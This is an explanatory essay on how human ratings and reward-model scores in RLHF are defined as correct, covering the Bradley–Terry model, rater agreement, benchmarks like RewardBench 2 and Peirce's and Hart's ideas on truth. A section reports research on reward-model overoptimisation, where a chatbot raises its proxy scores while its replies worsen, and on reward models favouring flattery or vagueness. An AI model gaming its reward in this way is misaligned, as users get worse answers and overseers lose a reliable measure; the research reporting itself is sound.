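# Defining correct human labels and reward-model outputs without an idealised judge

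## What it means to call a rating or a reward score correct

In machine learning, a label is the category, score or preference that a dataset records for an item, such as "spam" for an email, four out of five for a chatbot's reply, or "the second one is better" for a pair of replies. Developers train AI systems on some labels and test them on others. Many labels come from people, called raters, annotators or labellers, who read an item and record a verdict. Chatbot developers often also train a second system, a reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts, because it can score far more replies than people could read.

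Raters and reward models both make mistakes, but a mistake is a departure from some standard, and for many labels the standard is unclear. One attractive proposal is that the correct label is the one that an ideal judge with all the relevant information, plenty of time and no bias would give. Whether this can serve as a definition is a philosophical question, but it matters in practice because the standard for labels determines what counts as a fault in the systems that learn from them.

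Some labels can be checked against an event. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a label as the "answer" or "result" portion of an example, and ground truth as "Reality", meaning what actually happened. It gives the example of a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years. After six years, the prediction can be checked against whether the student graduated. No comparable event shows that one reply to a user was more helpful than another.

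### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually train chatbots on human verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model. Raters may grade one reply at a time, say from 1 to 5, but training data more often comes from comparisons between replies. A typical comparison scale has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight-point scales, which have no midpoint and so don't allow ties. Before training, developers often keep only which reply the rater chose and which she rejected, discarding the strength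 of her preference.

The step from choices to scores relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment of 1952; sports analysts have long used it to rank players from the results of their matches. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the probability that a rater prefers B to A becomes:

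P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for B gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95.

A standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number. For each comparison in the training data, the developer computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. The loss is small when the chosen reply scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected reply scores higher. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, it can also score replies that no rater has seen.

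The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged. A model can therefore be right or wrong about the order of two replies and the size of the gap between their scores, but a single score of 2.3 is neither correct nor incorrect on its own.

### The interest example and the condolence example

Two invented cases help separate the issues. In the first, a user asks what £1,000 becomes after ten years at 5% compound interest. Answer A plainly gives the correct figure, £1,629 (1,000 × 1.05¹⁰ is 1,628.89). Answer B is fluent and confident but gives £1,500, because it adds £50 a year and leaves out the interest on the interest. Three of five raters prefer B.

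Suppose a reward model fits these five verdicts exactly. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so 1/(1 + exp(r_A − r_B)) must equal 3/5. That makes r_B − r_A the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41, so the model scores the wrong answer 0.41 above the right one even though it predicts the raters well. A developer who trains a chatbot on these scores will push it towards answering £1,500.

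Real raters show similar tendencies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier findings that people judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are, and that preference models favour longer replies. The paper also analyses data from 1,396 people who first stated which qualities mattered to them in an AI's replies and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models. Length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey did not mention, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. But those text measures were rough, and when Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people's stated priorities were consistent with their ratings. So the raters were probably responding to substance as they perceived it, with surface features affecting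 that perception.

A reward model can also fail to predict raters' preferences, regardless of how good the answers are. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models preferred vague and jargon-filled replies at rates very different from the judges' rates. The usual accuracy test can miss this kind of failure because it checks only how often the model scores the chosen reply higher. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a growing share of the training pairs. With 10% of pairs swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the two replies' scores was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the pairs were swapped for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

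In the second case, no calculation can settle which response is better. A user wants to write to a colleague whose father has died. One draft is plain, with two sentences of sympathy and an offer to take over some work. The other is warmer and longer, and mentions grief and memory. If raters again split three to two, the formula gives the same gap of 0.41, so the score doesn't show whether the majority made an arithmetic error or preferred warmth. Lambert similarly contrasts two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States.

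If we add a third, religious draft, there may be no scores that fit the raters. Suppose one rater ranks the drafts, from best to worst, plain, warm, religious; another ranks them warm, religious, plain; and a third ranks them religious, plain, warm. Two of the three then prefer plain to warm, two prefer warm to religious, and two prefer religious to plain. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Bradley–Terry scores lie on a single line, so they can't reproduce a cycle, as Fang and colleagues note. The best fit here gives all three drafts the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

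### Three things a rating may be

A rater who picks B in the interest example may be reporting what she likes, judging the answer, or answering as one respondent in a poll. The same choice can be correct if she is doing one of these and incorrect if she is doing another.

Some projects explicitly ask raters for their own preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to rank replies by their personal preferences, values and interests and to ignore what the company or others might value. Under such instructions, a rater who liked B better and said so has given the correct label, regardless of the arithmetic. Her label is wrong if it misstates her preference, either by accident or because she had no preference to state. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,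 argue that raters often have no preference to state. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They accept that many choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad reply rest on stable preferences. It is less clear that a choice between the condolence drafts does.

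Showing raters the same pair of answers twice is a partial check on their ratings, because a reversal may be a change of mind rather than an error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which raters chose the answer they would prefer to receive and later saw some of the same pairs again. They chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeat comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

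Wu asked fifty participants to choose the better of two AI replies. Four times per participant, the page that asked for their reasons showed the rejected reply as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some went on to justify the reply they had rejected. This is limited evidence that the original labels were false, because participants may have clicked the reply they preferred and then missed the swap through a lapse of memory or attention. It does suggest that they did not hold their preferences very firmly.

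If the rating is a judgement about the answer, it is correct only if it meets a standard independent of the rater, and three of the five raters in the interest example don't meet it. A judgement can also fail because the raters are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. One rater may call the plain draft more helpful because it makes a practical offer, while another prefers the warm draft because it is comforting, and each may be right about the question as she understood it. Asking them again would not reveal the problem, because each would repeat her answer.

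The outside standard can also be the designers' preferences rather than a fact about the world. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, uses the term "extension" for projects in which raters try to choose as the designers would. His main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A label in such a project is wrong when the designers would have chosen differently.

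In a poll, by contrast, no single verdict is wrong merely because it is unusual, but the sample as a whole can mislead if it is too small or drawn from the wrong people. Five raters is a very small sample. If only 40% of a population preferred B, a random group of five would still produce a majority for B about 32% of the time. A majority label also discards how the raters were divided. Coyne adds that a project that wants to know a community's view should keep the share of raters on each side, because the division of opinion is what it is trying to estimate.

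Many projects never tell raters which of these tasks to do. Coyne quotes OpenAI's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and observes that a rater could take it as a question about company policy, her own view or the community's standards. The three-to-two split over compound interest could easily arise this way if two raters checked the sum and three chose the answer they enjoyed more. All five labels would then be correct answers to the questions the raters thought they were being asked, but the reward model would still end up favouring £1,500.

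### What makes a label correct, and how anyone finds out

You can find out what £1,000 becomes by working it out, using a website, asking a banker, or taking the majority answer from five bankers. Each method supplies evidence, some of it very good, but £1,629 is the right answer because of compound growth, not because any of these methods produces it. If every banker in the country said £1,500, they would all be wrong.

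Other verdicts make something true. When the members of a club elect a treasurer, their votes make that person treasurer rather than help anyone discover who the treasurer already was. A constitutive claim about labels says that a verdict makes a label correct in something like this way, whereas an evidential claim says only that the verdict is a sign that the label is correct. Coyne comes close to this distinction when he separates raters who track an external standard from raters who are "defining a new standard altogether". The latter belong to what he calls the authority model, in which a representative group of raters acts as a small legislature. He is concerned with the reasons such a group gives developers to act, not with whether its labels are true, but the same contrast applies to their truth.

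The two claims are easy to confuse in practice, because every project has to treat some labels, called gold labels, as right in order to check the rest. But treating a label as right does not make it right, and Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) tested gold labels in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*. Their task was entity linking, which means finding the names in a text and attaching each to the correct Wikipedia entry. They had crowdworkers confirm, change or remove the gold labels in eight standard datasets and the links produced by two automatic systems. The workers confirmed the systems' links about as often as the gold labels, or more often.

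This does not mean that the systems were more accurate, because people tend to accept what someone puts in front of them, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish an answer that a checker will pass from one that is correct. They also ask "who gets to decide that some annotation is incorrect?" This could mean who is best placed to find the error, or whose decision makes it an error. The first reading is surely the sensible one for a Wikipedia link, but it is much harder to say which reading fits the condolence drafts.

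### The ideal-judge schema

The ideal-judge definition is best written as a schema with two blanks:

A label L is correct for an item x if and only if J would give L to x in conditions C.

J is the judge, who may be a hypothetical person or a real one in hypothetical circumstances, and C is the conditions. For the interest example, J could be any of the five raters and C could be an hour with a calculator and the formula for compound interest. For the condolence example, J might be the bereaved colleague, the user, or a sympathetic person with long experience of such letters, and C might include knowing how close the colleague was to her father. The schema does not determine which label is correct until someone specifies J and C, since the colleague might well want the plain draft while the sympathetic outsider recommends the warm one.

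The schema is appealing because it allows that actual raters can be wrong, even all of them at once, while still tying correctness to human judgement. It also seems to apply to arithmetic as well as to messages of condolence. It descends from accounts of truth by the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and Hilary Putnam.

The phrase "if and only if" means that correctness and the judge's verdict always go together, but it leaves open which depends on which. The schema holds for the interest example, since a careful judge with a calculator would certainly prefer answer A. But she would prefer it because £1,629 is correct, so her verdict is only excellent evidence. To get a definition, we have to add the constitutive claim that A is correct because she would prefer it. That looks backwards for compound interest, though less obviously so for the two drafts, where it is hard to name any prior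 fact that the judge would be responding to.

A gap of 0.41 between two reward scores reflects the division among the raters. An ideal judge who would always choose answer A chooses it with probability 1, and no finite gap gives a probability of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Such a judge can therefore determine the order in which a reward model should rank two answers, but not how far apart their scores should be. To determine the gap, J would have to be a group whose members still differ under ideal conditions, or a single judge who does not always choose the same answer.

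## How rater judgements are turned into ground truth

Developers have no ideal judge to consult, so they pay raters to follow written instructions and use a set procedure to combine several raters' verdicts into one recorded answer. They treat this answer as ground truth when they train and test their systems. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that helps describe the authority of that answer.

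Hart imagines a game whose players at first apply the scoring rule themselves and may argue over whether a point counted. They then appoint a scorer and agree to abide by his rulings. His rulings are final, in that no player can change the official score, but the scoring rule has not changed and he can still misapply it. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer announces, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", and the scorer could not be wrong. The constitutive claim is true of scorer's discretion, where the ruling makes the score correct, but not of the ordinary game, where the ruling only settles which score everyone will act on.

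### From instructions to one label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected the labels for InstructGPT. The company used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. It asked them to work out what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where this was very unclear. A label was therefore right if it matched the user's intention. But the users took no part in the labelling, so they could not correct a contractor who misread their request, which the paper acknowledges could happen.

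The instructions also changed. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they compared replies for the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A full answer to a dangerous question could therefore be the right choice in the training data and the wrong one in the evaluation, without any contractor making a mistake. Only the developers could decide which priority applied. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, argue that power usually lies with experts and developers, who define the categories and pass them on to workers who seldom get a chance to challenge them. OpenAI's chat room is at most a partial exception, since contractors could ask what a rule meant but couldn't change it.

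Instructions may also fail to get the standard across. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers sent a labelling company written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. They later agreed with the company's raters only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries, when guessing would have given 25%. They attributed much of the disagreement among raters to the questions, many of which had no clear right answer, especially when the texts were similar.

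When several people have rated an item, the team must decide what to record. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls this step adjudication. A team may keep all the ratings, use the majority's rating (sometimes called a silver label), or use an expert's rating as the gold label. Several people interviewed for the paper believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still recorded a single gold label for each because the next stage of their project needed one.

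A stricter method is to keep only the items on which all raters agree. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes a "golden set" of comparisons on which all three raters made the same choice. This removes many doubtful cases, but it can't guarantee that the remaining labels are right. Suppose a project picks three of the five raters from the interest example at random. It has a one in ten chance of picking the three who prefer £1,500, and it would then record the wrong answer as correct. A pair of condolence drafts that splits the same raters three to two has a nine in ten chance of being dropped, so the golden set would contain few such cases.

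### What agreement rates can show

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures are typical. The raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed on 72% of comparisons in the training data. Agreement among the raters in *HREF* (2024), who had university degrees and had passed a qualification test, ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. In *RMB*, agreement was 70% on which reply was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful.

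In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people repeated their own earlier choice 68% of the time, which suggests that raters may agree with themselves little more often than they agree with each other. Agreement is much higher when graders have an answer to check against. For *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering compared a language model's solutions with reference answers. Their verdicts matched those of an automated grader, GPT-4o mini, between 90.9% and 94.8% of the time on three sets of problems. This is agreement between people and a machine rather than between experts, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

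An agreement rate of 73% sounds respectable, but raters who tossed coins would agree on half of all pairs. The figure is also compatible with very different situations:

- Raters make occasional slips. Every pair has a reply that everyone would choose on a good day, and each rater chooses it 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).
- Many pairs are toss-ups. Raters all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest (0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73).
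- There is a lasting minority. On every pair, 84% of raters prefer one reply and 16% prefer the other, and nobody ever wavers.

Taking the majority of three raters corrects slips well, since the majority would choose the better reply about 93% of the time. It doesn't help with toss-ups, where the majority's choice is random. If a minority consistently prefers the other reply, the majority label records the larger group's taste as if everybody shared it.

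When researchers on the 2020 summarisation project replaced single labels with the most common of three, the labels' agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. Pooling the labels would not have helped if all the disagreement had come from toss-ups, but slips and a lasting minority would both produce such a rise. Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish slips from a lasting minority, because people in a lasting minority would repeat their choices nearly every time. The 68% repeat rate is far below that. Together, these findings suggest slips, but they come from different projects with different raters, and the repeat rate comes from a small sample.

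The summarisation project treated its researchers' choices as the standard for the raters and let the researchers overrule them. Yet the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, according to the InstructGPT paper, and the raters agreed with each other at least as often.

### Training and testing on the labels

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Four replies yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so a contractor who misunderstands one prompt can add dozens of bad comparisons to the training data. The loss is calculated the same way for careful and careless choices, so nothing in training identifies bad labels, though good labels on similar items can outweigh them.

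After training, developers measure held-out accuracy, which is the reward model's accuracy on comparisons they kept out of the training data. These labels come from the same process as the training labels, so the test can show where the model fails to predict the raters' verdicts, but not where the raters misjudged the replies. In the interest example, a reward model that prefers £1,629 matches two of the five verdicts and scores 40%, while one that prefers £1,500 scores 60%.

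The best possible accuracy depends on why the raters disagree. If 73% agreement comes entirely from slips, a model that always picks the reply most raters favour will match 84% of the labels. If it comes from toss-ups, no model can match more than 73% on average. A developer who sees a score of 73% can't tell from the score alone whether the model has room to improve.

The researchers in the 2019 project called it "perilous" to evaluate a system with people from the group that had supplied its training labels. Success would show that the system matched those people's judgements, but not that the judgements captured what the researchers cared about. Such an evaluation would also reward a system for exploiting quirks in how its raters worked.

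Developers also use the labels to check automated judges, which are language models that grade replies in place of people. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on benchmarks whose "ground truth" was a verdict from human raters or from the language model GPT-4. The researchers also asked twelve judges to score the same replies ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time.

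Agreement rates depend on how ties are counted. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave a higher score to the reply GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of cases. Counting ties as agreement raises the figure to 92.6%. The people who write the test therefore decide whether a judge that gives two condolence drafts four out of five each is right or wrong.

### A reward model in place of the raters

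A chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model can be over-optimised, meaning that its scores keep rising while its replies get worse by the standard the scores were meant to track. Measuring this with human raters is expensive because it takes a great many new ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the raters with a model.

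"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as its "gold" model. The researchers scored pairs of replies with it and always marked the higher-scoring reply as preferred, which gave them 100,000 artificial comparisons. They used these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

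They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the probabilities of different replies have shifted from those of the original model. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence and the original model's average gold score is set to zero, the gold score R followed these formulas:

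Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants estimated from the data. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, returning to its starting level at twice that distance. The proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little.

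Random error in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, because picking the top-scoring reply partly selects for errors that raise the score. Under the assumptions Gao and colleagues make about the noise, it can't explain why the gold score falls. They attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

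In this experiment the gold model cannot be wrong, because Gao and colleagues define the ground truth as its output. That makes it a case of scorer's discretion. If the gold model had learned from InstructGPT's contractors to score £1,500 higher, a proxy that scored £1,629 higher would count as mistaken. The definition is legitimate, because the aim was to measure how a proxy diverges from the gold model it copies. Gao and colleagues say explicitly that the experiment does not cover a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. A rater may choose a reply that only appears to do what she intended, and their results don't show how much harm that does.

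Later work has extended the result but still uses a model in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much additional preference data helps. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

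Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and found the same slow growth even though about a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. This is encouraging for projects whose raters make mistakes, but the noise in this experiment was random variation around a standard that the experiment itself supplied. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

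### How RewardBench 2 decides which answer is right

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, without relying on preferences, which they considered too subjective for their purpose. It has 1,865 cases in six domains. In every domain except Ties, each case has one right reply and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The method for deciding which reply is right varies by domain.

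| Domain | Cases | What fixes the right answer | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently classify a reply as accurate or inaccurate and must agree | Researchers spot-check examples |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program tests a constraint, such as not using the letter u | Researchers check that obeying it did not spoil the reply |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote picks out candidate right and wrong replies | Researchers verify every case |
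| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rubrics on when to refuse | Researchers verify every case |
| Focus | 495 | The right reply answers the original prompt, and the wrong ones answer altered versions | Researchers verify the method but not every case |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers write questions with several right answers | Researchers verify the answers |

The mathematics procedure guards against a mistaken majority. If most candidate replies wrongly said £1,500, that figure would win the vote, but a researcher who worked out the sum should reject it. The factuality procedure offers less protection, because two language models may make the same error and a spot check may miss it. In the safety domain, the right answer depends on a policy about what a chatbot should refuse. Malik and colleagues tried to be cautious where users might disagree about this, but a researcher checking a case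 can only confirm that the label follows the policy.

The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If raters split three to two between "red" and "green", none of them has made a mistake. Ties is the part of the benchmark most like the condolence drafts, though the colour question has a known list of right answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used RewardBench 2 as an answer key for automated judges but left out Ties because its judges had to choose one best reply.

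An answer key can also be correct and still be a poor guide to training. The accuracy of a reply and the usefulness of a reward model for training are separate things, and a benchmark may measure one better than the other. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse chatbots after training. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their new benchmark and results from best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, the benchmark identified weak reward models but hardly distinguished the decent ones, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different family of language models from the chatbot.

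### Agreement and validity

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and concluded that labelling is a form of measurement. A team has to define a concept, design a way of measuring it, apply the method to each item, and check the results for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the intended concept. Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability, but raters who misread the instructions in the same way will also agree. If all five raters preferred £1,500, they would agree completely, and every label would be wrong as a judgement of accuracy.

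Several interviewees knew this and still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expected it. One had studied gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other. Her team labelled longer stretches of text so that the raters would agree more often. Agreement improved, but a claim that a lawyer repeated three times might count only once, although the interviewee believed that repetition affects listeners.

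Harvey and colleagues trace bad labels to five sources, any of which could cause a three-to-two split. *Error* means a rater fails to follow the instructions, perhaps because she is tired and doesn't check the sum. *Ambiguity* means the instructions are unclear, as when raters are asked for the more "helpful" reply without being told what that means. *Impossibility* means the item lacks the information needed to label it. For example, raters can't tell from the two condolence drafts how close the colleague was to her father. *Subjectivity* means the label depends on the rater's own values or opinions. *Identity* means the wrong kind of rater supplied the label, as when an AI system answers a survey meant to collect human preferences.

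In each case only four of the ten possible pairs of raters agree, so the agreement rate doesn't show why the raters disagree, though the remedy depends on the reason. Retraining raters may reduce errors but can't supply information that the item lacks, and better instructions won't turn an AI system into a human respondent. Harvey and colleagues recommend asking raters the same question again later and letting them say that an item can't be labelled. They cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a repeat test.

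The interviews come from a small group of researchers in North America, so they are weak evidence about commercial labelling firms. But they aren't needed to show that agreement does not establish validity, since a single case of raters making the same mistake is enough to prove it.

### Final, or unable to be wrong?

Much of the practice makes sense only if raters are scorers in Hart's ordinary game. Researchers verify majority votes, compare raters with experts and correct gold labels after publication, and audits of benchmarks find faulty answers. These checks would be pointless if a label were correct simply because the procedure had produced it. During training and testing, developers treat the labels as if they could not be wrong, even though labels are fallible. Players can likewise act on an official score that they privately think is mistaken.

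Smart and colleagues hold that ground truth in computer science does not exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. That is true of a file of gold labels, which people made and could have made differently, but not of what £1,000 becomes at 5% compound interest. In complaining that workers can't challenge the categories, they also seem to assume that a category can be wrong, which would be impossible under scorer's discretion, where whatever the scorer decides is correct.

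Harvey and colleagues remark in a footnote that annotation would be unnecessary if ground truth were available for every item. This fits the interest example, where a calculator could replace all five raters. It doesn't fit a project meant to record the raters' own preferences, because researchers have to consult the raters somehow to learn what they prefer. The remark therefore holds only if raters are reporting something that exists apart from their verdicts.

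Hart adds that a game can survive a scorer's occasional mistakes. But if he ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players go on accepting his rulings, they are playing a different game, "scorer's discretion". Similarly, if a project discovers that its raters are rewarding the wrong sum and keeps the labels anyway, "correct" has come to mean "what our raters chose". With the condolence drafts, raters have no rule to misapply unless the instructions give one, such as choosing the draft that the bereaved colleague would rather receive. Without a rule, the majority's choice can still be final, but nobody could show that it was a mistake.

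## Peirce: the opinion that inquiry would settle on

For Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher and scientist who founded pragmatism, an opinion is final if further inquiry would never overturn it, however long it went on, and a true opinion is one that is final in this way. A majority label can be final in the weaker sense that nobody will look at it again. In the ideal-judge schema, J becomes a community of inquirers with no fixed membership and no end date, and C becomes inquiry that goes on long enough and uses good methods.

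### Four ways to settle an opinion

"The Fixation of Belief" (1877) starts from doubt, which Peirce describes as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape. He calls this struggle inquiry and says that its only aim is to settle opinion. He then compares four methods of settling opinion and argues that three of them fail.

The method of tenacity is to cling to what you already believe. Peirce recalls a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Under the method of authority, an institution decides what everyone should believe and silences those who disagree. Under the a priori method, people discuss matters and adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. Peirce likens this to the development of taste, which he thinks is always partly a matter of fashion. These methods fail when people notice that others, in other places or times, have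 believed something different. They then suspect that something other than the facts has determined their own beliefs, and they begin to doubt them.

The fourth method, science, lets beliefs depend on something that our thinking can't affect. It assumes that there are real things whose properties don't depend on what we think of them, and that these things act on our senses in regular ways. Anyone who has enough experience and reasons about it enough should therefore reach the same conclusion.

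Any of the four methods could settle the label in the interest example. A rater might stick to her first choice of £1,500, a project manager might rule in its favour, or the raters might discuss it and find the round figure more natural. But £1,000 at 5% compound interest earns £52.50 in its second year, whereas answer B is based on £50. Neither habit nor a ruling can change how much interest is earned, which is why Peirce cares about how an opinion is settled as well as whether it is settled.

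### What "true" means in practice

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce distinguishes three grades of clearness. You reach the lowest when you can recognise examples of a thing, the next when you can define it in words, and the highest when you can say what practical effects to expect from it. For instance, to call a diamond hard is to say that many other substances won't scratch it.

Peirce then applies this test to truth. He accepts the verbal definition that a true belief represents the real as it is, where the real is whatever has characteristics that don't depend on what anyone thinks. But we can't tell from this definition what to expect of a true belief that we wouldn't expect of a false one. He answers that inquirers who start from different opinions will end up agreeing on the true one. Truth is "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate",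 and the real is what that opinion represents.

Peirce gives the example of scientists measuring the speed of light. One studies the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory methods. Their results differ at first but move closer together as each improves his method. In a footnote, Peirce explains that "fated" means only what is sure to come true, as in "We are all fated to die."

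The phrase "the end of inquiry", a common summary of Peirce's view, is also easy to misread. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, explains that "end" means a goal, not a last day. Bertrand Russell missed this when he objected that the last man on earth would be too busy keeping warm to have wise opinions. Legg compares inquiry to the calculation of π, which gets closer with each decimal place and never finishes. Peirce's view also doesn't require a moment when people have answered every question, since each question could be answered at some time without such a moment ever arriving.

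### From "will" to "would"

In the same essay Peirce imagines a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything else touches it. In 1878 he thought that little depended on whether the diamond was hard, and that the question concerned "the arrangement of our language" more than the meaning of our ideas.

That reply suits a definition of truth as what inquirers will in fact agree on, but the definition has an odd consequence for labels. Suppose a company deletes a pair of answers after one rater has seen it. Nobody will inquire into the pair again, so no final opinion about it will form. On this definition the pair then has no correct label, and whether the rater made a mistake depends on how long the company kept the pair.

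Peirce came to regret his wording. Klemick's *Constitution, Causation, and the Final Opinion* cites a text of 1907 in which truth is the result to which sufficient inquiry "would ultimately lead", whether or not anyone reaches it. On this version, the diamond was hard because it would have resisted scratching, and the deleted pair has a correct label because careful checking would have settled on answer A. This wording was not entirely new, since Peirce's drafts of 1872 already mention what sufficient investigation would lead to. But only the later wording is of much use for labels, because most labels get a few seconds of one person's attention and no further inquiry. Hilary Putnam later required only conditions good enough for the question at hand, rather than endless inquiry.

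### A definition, a prediction or a hope

In *Of Hopes and Hinges*, Klemick discusses a careful statement of Peirce's principle: if a hypothesis is true, people would believe it if they inquired into it long enough and well enough. Together with its converse, this could serve as a definition of truth, though Peirce's interpreters disagree about whether he meant it as one.

Klemick argues that Peirce meant to define truth as the opinion that inquiry would settle on. In a 1901 dictionary entry, Peirce wrote that the truth of the statement that Caesar crossed the Rubicon "consists in" the fact that the further we push our studies, the more strongly that conclusion will force itself on us. In 1905 he added that a question has no true answer if opinion on it would never stop swinging back and forth, even in favourable circumstances. These passages are hard to read as anything weaker than a definition,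 though Klemick finds the resulting theory of truth implausible.

Other interpreters think Peirce was describing what follows from calling something true. According to Klemick, Cheryl Misak reads the principle as a description of what to expect of true statements, while Christopher Hookway reads it as a description of what we commit ourselves to when we accept a statement as true. Expecting a result is different from defining something by it. When you post a parcel, for example, you expect it to arrive, but its arrival isn't part of what posting means.

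Whether inquiry converges is a separate question. Wilson (2018), in *Peirce's hypothesis of the final opinion*, argues that Peirce offered convergence as an empirical hypothesis, which we should accept provisionally and which depends on the course of experience. Peirce did sometimes argue this way, as in 1885, when he pointed out that directories, guidebooks and dictionaries are full of questions that people have already settled for good.

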